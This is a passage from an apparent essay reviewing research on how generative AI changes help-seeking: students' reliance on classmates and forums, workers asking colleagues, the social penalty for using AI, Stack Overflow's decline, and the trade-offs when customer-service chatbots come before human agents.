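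*The Evolving Usage of GenAI by Computing Students* (2024) reports that within a year AI had become computing students' second most used source of help, almost level with online search, while reliance on classmates and instructors had fallen slightly. AI's rise then seems to have slowed. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), students at several institutions ranked AI behind online search and friends, and university students' rankings had barely changed since 2023–24. High school students put friends and classmates first.

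Trust in AI has not risen as fast as its use. In *Understanding Programming Students' Help-Seeking Preferences in the Era of Generative AI*, Penney, Acharya and colleagues (2025) had 20 beginners study a programming topic, half with ChatGPT and half with a human tutor on Discord, a chat platform. The students liked ChatGPT's speed but were reluctant to rely on it for entirely new topics because its accuracy varied. They preferred it for common topics and low-stakes questions, and otherwise favoured instructors and tutors. This division makes sense for beginners, who can't easily tell when an explanation of something new is wrong.

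Students will also use AI help that they don't think is better than a person's. In *Evaluating AI-Powered Learning Assistants in Engineering Higher Education* (2025), 17% of engineering students rated an AI assistant's help better than human help, 49% about the same and 34% worse. But 68% found it more convenient, so at least half thought it was more convenient but not better. In addition, 47% were more comfortable asking it than asking a person.

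The 2023 survey helps to explain this comfort. About 68% of the students were comfortable asking ChatGPT, 72% asking a classmate privately and 66% asking an instructor or teaching assistant privately. Only 47% were comfortable asking in front of other students. The main advantage of ChatGPT for a single question was therefore privacy. Students with many questions could also avoid owing their friends help in return, since one student interviewed for the study tried to keep "at least a 50/50-ish balance" between asking his friends for help and giving it.

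Few students want AI to replace people altogether. Of 330 students in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), 12 (3.6%) preferred an AI tutor alone. In written answers, more than half said that an AI tutor should never give them the answer directly.

### What happens to study groups

For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. Thirteen said that when they asked classmates for help, AI was now often involved. Some classmates told them to ask ChatGPT, and others asked it themselves and passed on the answer. One student who passed on an answer this way thought "I did nothing" when thanked warmly for it.

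Eleven of the 17 students had noticed effects on their student community, such as isolation. One said that every class used to have a busy Discord group for homework questions, and that the groups still existed but hardly anyone talked in them. Others missed working through hard assignments with friends, though one was glad not to spend a whole evening stuck on one problem. These are recollections from a few students, and Hou and colleagues caution that nobody had yet checked them against records.

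Records from one large programming course fit what the students said. *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* (2026) reports enrolment, forum posts and office-hours visits for each term, so posts and visits per student can be calculated.

| Term | Forum posts per student | Office-hours visits per student |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 1.9 | |
| Autumn 2023 | 2.0 | |
| Spring 2024 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Autumn 2024 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
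| Spring 2025 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autumn 2025 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Posts fell by about 60% in two years, and visits nearly halved between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The course did not permit AI until autumn 2025, so if AI caused these declines, students were using it without permission. Visits recovered somewhat that term, but the course also started letting students retake assessments, which gave them a new reason to come. Without a comparison course, the records are not enough to separate these causes.

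Other teachers have noticed something similar. *Oversight in Action* (2024) cites an introductory course at Berkeley where forum posts fell and students finished their homework faster after the staff introduced an AI assistant. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), six professors (24%) mentioned changes in emails, office hours or other contact with students, including one who received far fewer emails about course logistics.

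*The GPT Surprise* (2024) has the strongest design, a randomised trial with 5,831 students from 146 countries in an online programming course. Offering some of them a GPT-4 chat tool reduced average participation in several parts of the class, although students who used it seem to have done better in the exam. The way the course advertised the tool may have caused some of the drop, and class participation is not a direct measure of how often students ask people for help.

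### Asking colleagues after using AI

Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, found little earlier research on whether office workers who use AI ask each other for less help. They showed 248 US office workers ten scenes each, in which the worker was preparing a presentation due that day. The worker had used an AI tool for part of the job in most scenes and no AI in the others. Participants rated how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 5.

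Using AI lowered the score by 0.24 points on average, a small to medium effect (d of roughly 0.33, based on the spread in the researchers' pilot data). The effect depended on the task.

| Task | Change in help-seeking score when the worker had used AI |
|---|---|
| Coming up with ideas | −0.41 |
| Getting feedback on the work | −0.26 |
| Getting reassurance | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Finding information | −0.12 (not significant) |

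The small change for finding information is only limited comfort, because people already wanted a colleague least for that task. They most wanted a colleague for reassurance, with or without AI. One participant said that someone who had worked on the same project could offer "peer validation" that a tool could not fully replicate.

The score didn't clearly depend on whether the AI assisted with the task or did all of it, or on whether it had access to the company's documents. But it was 0.31 points lower when the worker had used AI privately than when they had used it in a shared workspace, where colleagues could see the conversation. Half the AI scenes were of each kind, so these figures imply that private use lowered the score by about 0.4 points compared with using no AI, and shared use by about 0.1. Participants said that in a shared workspace they wouldn't have to explain the problem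 from scratch, and the colleague could see that they had already tried to solve it.

These are stated intentions about an imaginary colleague. Each participant saw scenes both with and without AI and may have guessed what the researchers were comparing. Chow and colleagues recruited only people who used AI at least a few times a week and did not distrust it, so the effect may be smaller among other workers.

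There is less evidence from real workplaces, and it is mixed. Chow and colleagues cite a survey of service employees in China in which those who worked more with AI sought less help from others, apparently because they felt better able to manage alone. They also cite research in which frequent AI users were lonelier but gave their colleagues more help. In Kraut and Yang's experiment, some of the ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks said they had asked other people instead. Counting the questions employees asked each other before and after they got AI would settle the matter, but none of these studies did so.

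### Being seen to use AI

Workers who ask a chatbot avoid the embarrassment of asking a colleague, but they can lose standing if colleagues find out. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. Workers expected others to think them less competent and less motivated for using AI, and others did judge AI users that way.

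The researchers compared AI users with people who got other help as well as with people who worked unaided. Their earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), reports that participants rated AI users as lazier, less diligent and less competent than employees who got help from another source. In a hiring task with real incentives, people who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire those who did. Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* adds that people judged AI users more harshly than people who asked a colleague for help.

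The same penalty appears when the work is identical. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had engineers (1,026, according to the working paper's abstract) review code that another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. Reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed AI had helped, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

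Workers may therefore be wrong to think that asking a chatbot is socially safer than asking a person. In the experiments by Brooks and colleagues, people thought more highly of a partner who asked them for advice. Someone who turns to a chatbot for fear of looking incompetent gives up that benefit and, if anyone notices, also risks looking lazy.

People can avoid the social penalty for using AI by hiding their use. In PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Reif said the research began with employees who hesitated to use AI because of how it would look, and with surveys suggesting that people hid their use. Seven of the 17 students interviewed for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* brought up shame or stigma without being asked, and one described a seminar where about half the class was afraid to use AI although the rules allowed it. If the penalty leads workers to use AI in private,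 and private use makes them less inclined to ask a colleague, the penalty could reduce contact between colleagues. This inference combines two separate sets of experiments, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

Chow and colleagues' results suggest that companies could try to break this pattern by moving AI into shared workspaces. But the scenarios in their study described a friendly team. In an office where people look down on AI users, a shared workspace would let colleagues see who uses AI.

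### The answers nobody else can read

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions, other programmers answer them, and readers vote for the best answers. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports that the monthly total has fallen by more than 99% from its peak of 207,204 in March 2014. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports 3,862 questions for December 2025, 78% fewer than a year earlier. By July 2026, the monthly total had fallen by another 63%.

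AI can't have caused all of the fall in questions on Stack Overflow. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, and Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* also puts the peak long before generative AI. But the decline has since sped up. Techzine's figures imply about 17,600 questions in December 2024, an average fall of about 20% a year since the peak. Over the following year the number fell by 78%, which is far too steep to be the old trend continuing. The most likely cause is the one Techzine gives, that programmers now use AI assistants built into the software they write code in.

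Other public forums have held up better. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities that answer practical questions, on subjects such as law, money and computers, with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's launch, posts to the practical communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, compared with the same months a year earlier. The result rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. By 2024–25, the share of AI-written posts had grown only two or three percentage points more in the practical communities than in the hobby ones, too little to mask a large fall in human-written posts.

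The paper also shows how easily a researcher could have mistaken an existing decline for an effect of ChatGPT. After the launch, posts in communities for idle curiosity, such as one that explains things simply, fell by 18.3% relative to hobby communities, a fall that chance alone would rarely produce. But the curiosity communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year. Earlier estimates of ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow, such as falls of 14% and 25%, did not compare the site with similar communities that AI could not easily replace.

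People may have kept asking questions in Reddit's practical communities because they can't immediately test a chatbot's answer to a legal problem, for example, the way programmers can by running the code. Ibrahim and Zaki's main comparison also ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used AI. Posts to the practical communities were up 24% in 2024–25, but Google had begun sending readers to Reddit in new ways by then, so the increase is weak evidence about AI's effect.

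Where people do stop posting questions publicly, the loss falls mostly on those who would have read the answers. In a hypothetical example, a programmer can get past an error in 30 minutes by posting a question or in 5 by asking a chatbot, so the chatbot saves her 25 minutes. But a public answer would have saved 40 later readers 10 minutes each. Even if 36 of them could get the same help from a chatbot, the other four would lose 40 minutes in total, more than she saved. She has no reason to consider these readers and may not know they exist.

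Nothing would be lost if chatbots could help all 40 readers, so the loss is greatest for new problems that chatbots can't yet solve. Chatbots learned partly from public answers to older problems. Other people also don't get to check private answers. A student in the 2023 interviews pointed out that Stack Overflow's readers vote the best answer to the top, and that with ChatGPT "you don't really get any of that".

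When class groups go quiet, the effect is the same on a smaller scale. One student told Hou and colleagues that she used to browse the class forum and chat to see what others had asked, but stopped when she began using ChatGPT more. Browsing also used to let students who were too shy to post learn from other people's questions.

### Starting with a chatbot that may pass you on

In customer service, the company often decides whether the customer first deals with a person or a chatbot. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent experience with one or the other.

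| | Chatbot | Human agent |
|---|---|---|
| Waited less than a minute | 77–79% | 24–33% |
| Solved the problem | 34–42% | 79–87% |
| Satisfaction out of 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

A customer who starts with a chatbot that fails has to wait for an agent anyway. If the chatbot takes b minutes and solves the problem with probability p, the queue takes w minutes and the agent takes s, the expected times are:

agent first = w + s

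chatbot first = b + (1 − p) × (w + s)

Starting with the chatbot saves time on average when p is greater than b ÷ (w + s). Suppose the chatbot takes 3 minutes and solves 38% of problems (the middle of the range in the survey), while an agent takes 5 minutes and always succeeds.

| | 10-minute queue | 1-minute queue |
|---|---|---|
| Agent first | 15.0 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Chatbot first, then join the queue | 12.3 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
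| Chatbot first, while holding a place in the queue | 10.4 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The chatbot is worth trying if it succeeds more than 20% of the time with the long queue, or more than half the time with the short one. The average is 12.3 minutes, but of every 100 customers, 38 finish in 3 minutes and 62 take 18, which is longer than if they had gone straight to an agent.

For the company, sending everyone to the chatbot first cuts agents' time from 5 minutes per customer to 3.1, whatever the length of the queue. When the queue is short, the company saves this staff time by making its customers wait slightly longer. Kagan and colleagues cite earlier research in which customers disliked service chatbots because they saw them as a way to cut costs at customers' expense.

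Kagan and colleagues ran an experiment to find out what puts customers off chatbots. Participants chose between two ways of being served and then had to sit through some of their choices. In a typical case, one option was 20 seconds in a queue and 20 seconds with an agent. The other was 20 seconds with a chatbot, followed by the same queue and agent if the chatbot failed. If the chatbot succeeded half the time, both options took 40 seconds on average.

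The researchers first removed the uncertainty and any mention of a chatbot, so that people chose between one stage of service and two. Someone who cared only about saving time would have picked the two-stage option in about 5.5 of 11 choices. People picked it in 4.5 when the waits were short and 4.3 when the researchers doubled them. They picked it even less often when they didn't know whether they would need the second stage. Telling people that the first stage was a chatbot clearly reduced its use further only with the longer waits.

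People seem to dislike being transferred, and not knowing whether they will be, more than they dislike dealing with a chatbot. In an experiment where the chatbot and the human were equally quick and reliable, 56 of 113 people, about half, chose the human. The experiment may understate the dislike of chatbots, though, because fewer people chose the chatbot when a real research assistant played the agent.

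Telling people the average wait for each option made them more willing to start with the chatbot, mainly when waits were long. When waits were short, it helped if the chatbot told them it couldn't solve a problem instead of offering a wrong solution. The researchers also estimate that a company could reduce its staffing costs by moving customers up the queue when the chatbot couldn't help them. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the published version of this research, concludes that a company adding a chatbot must also rethink its staffing and queues.

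Whether people prefer a human also depends on the kind of problem. *Exploring Online Help-Seeking Tendencies* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined existing data, an online experiment and observations of real users. It found that people preferred human agents to service robots when they had trouble with something practical, but showed no notable preference when they were doing something for enjoyment. Someone whose payment has failed needs a particular outcome, so the chatbot's lower chance of providing it matters more to them than to someone stuck in a game. Astvansh (2025) analysed a retailer's customer chats and found that customers preferred a human agent when they wanted detailed or sensitive information. This is the reverse of what people did with embarrassing debts, perhaps because a customer asking about a missing refund worries more about a mistake than about being judged.

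### AI chat against ordinary search

Choosing a concert is more like a leisure activity than resolving a failed payment, and it doesn't require an agent. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 362 people from New York and New Jersey searched about 4,000 real events for one they would like to attend. The researchers randomly gave them ordinary filters and a search box, an AI chat, or both. Participants then chose repeatedly between a ticket and various sums of money. One in 20 received what they had chosen, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly.

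| | Filters | AI chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value placed on the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Minutes spent searching | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Satisfaction with the event, out of 7 | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |

People with only the chat searched the longest and were the least satisfied. They valued their events significantly less than people with both tools did, but the difference from people with only filters could be due to chance. Adding the chat to the filters had no clear benefit or harm.

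The chat did worst among people who were just browsing. Those looking for a particular artist, venue or team did as well with it as with the other tools. Unlike a list of categories, an empty chat box doesn't show people who are browsing what is available, so these users asked for kinds of events that weren't on offer or searched too narrowly. Typing requests also seems to have tired them, and they often took one of the first suggestions. The medical chatbot users who left out symptoms had a similar problem, because they didn't know what to mention.

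Allu and Kagan found no difference between an older AI model and two newer ones. This is weak evidence that better AI wouldn't help, because the same software chose the events in every case and the models only wrote the replies around them. A chatbot that asked what someone had enjoyed last year, or offered a few unexpected suggestions, might do much better.

### When a failed attempt costs little

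Students and customers face a similar choice between a quick chatbot and a more reliable person, but students are more willing to start with the chatbot. One reason is that they lose less time if it fails. If a chatbot takes a student 1 minute and a teaching assistant takes 30, including the wait, then by the formula for the customer queue, the chatbot is worth trying if it has more than about a 3% chance of solving the problem. The student can also read the chatbot's answer while she waits for the teaching assistant, whereas a customer whose attempt fails may have to go to the back of the queue.

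Asking for help is also more awkward in some settings than in others. A student may feel foolish asking a teaching assistant to explain the same thing a third time, but few people feel indebted to an airline's agent for finding a lost suitcase. A chatbot's patience therefore matters little to customers, who mostly want their problem solved. A worker risks looking ignorant for asking a colleague or lazy for using AI, so using a chatbot privately is tempting even when the colleague would give a better answer.

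Using a chatbot is less risky for students, workers and customers if they can still reach a person afterwards, but whether they can depends partly on other people. An airline can remove its telephone number, and a university class group can go quiet without anyone deciding it should, once enough members ask ChatGPT instead. One student interviewed by Hou and colleagues said, "Even if I don't use it, I definitely still indirectly use it." She had never used AI and preferred not to, but the friends she asked for help gave her what they had got from ChatGPT.
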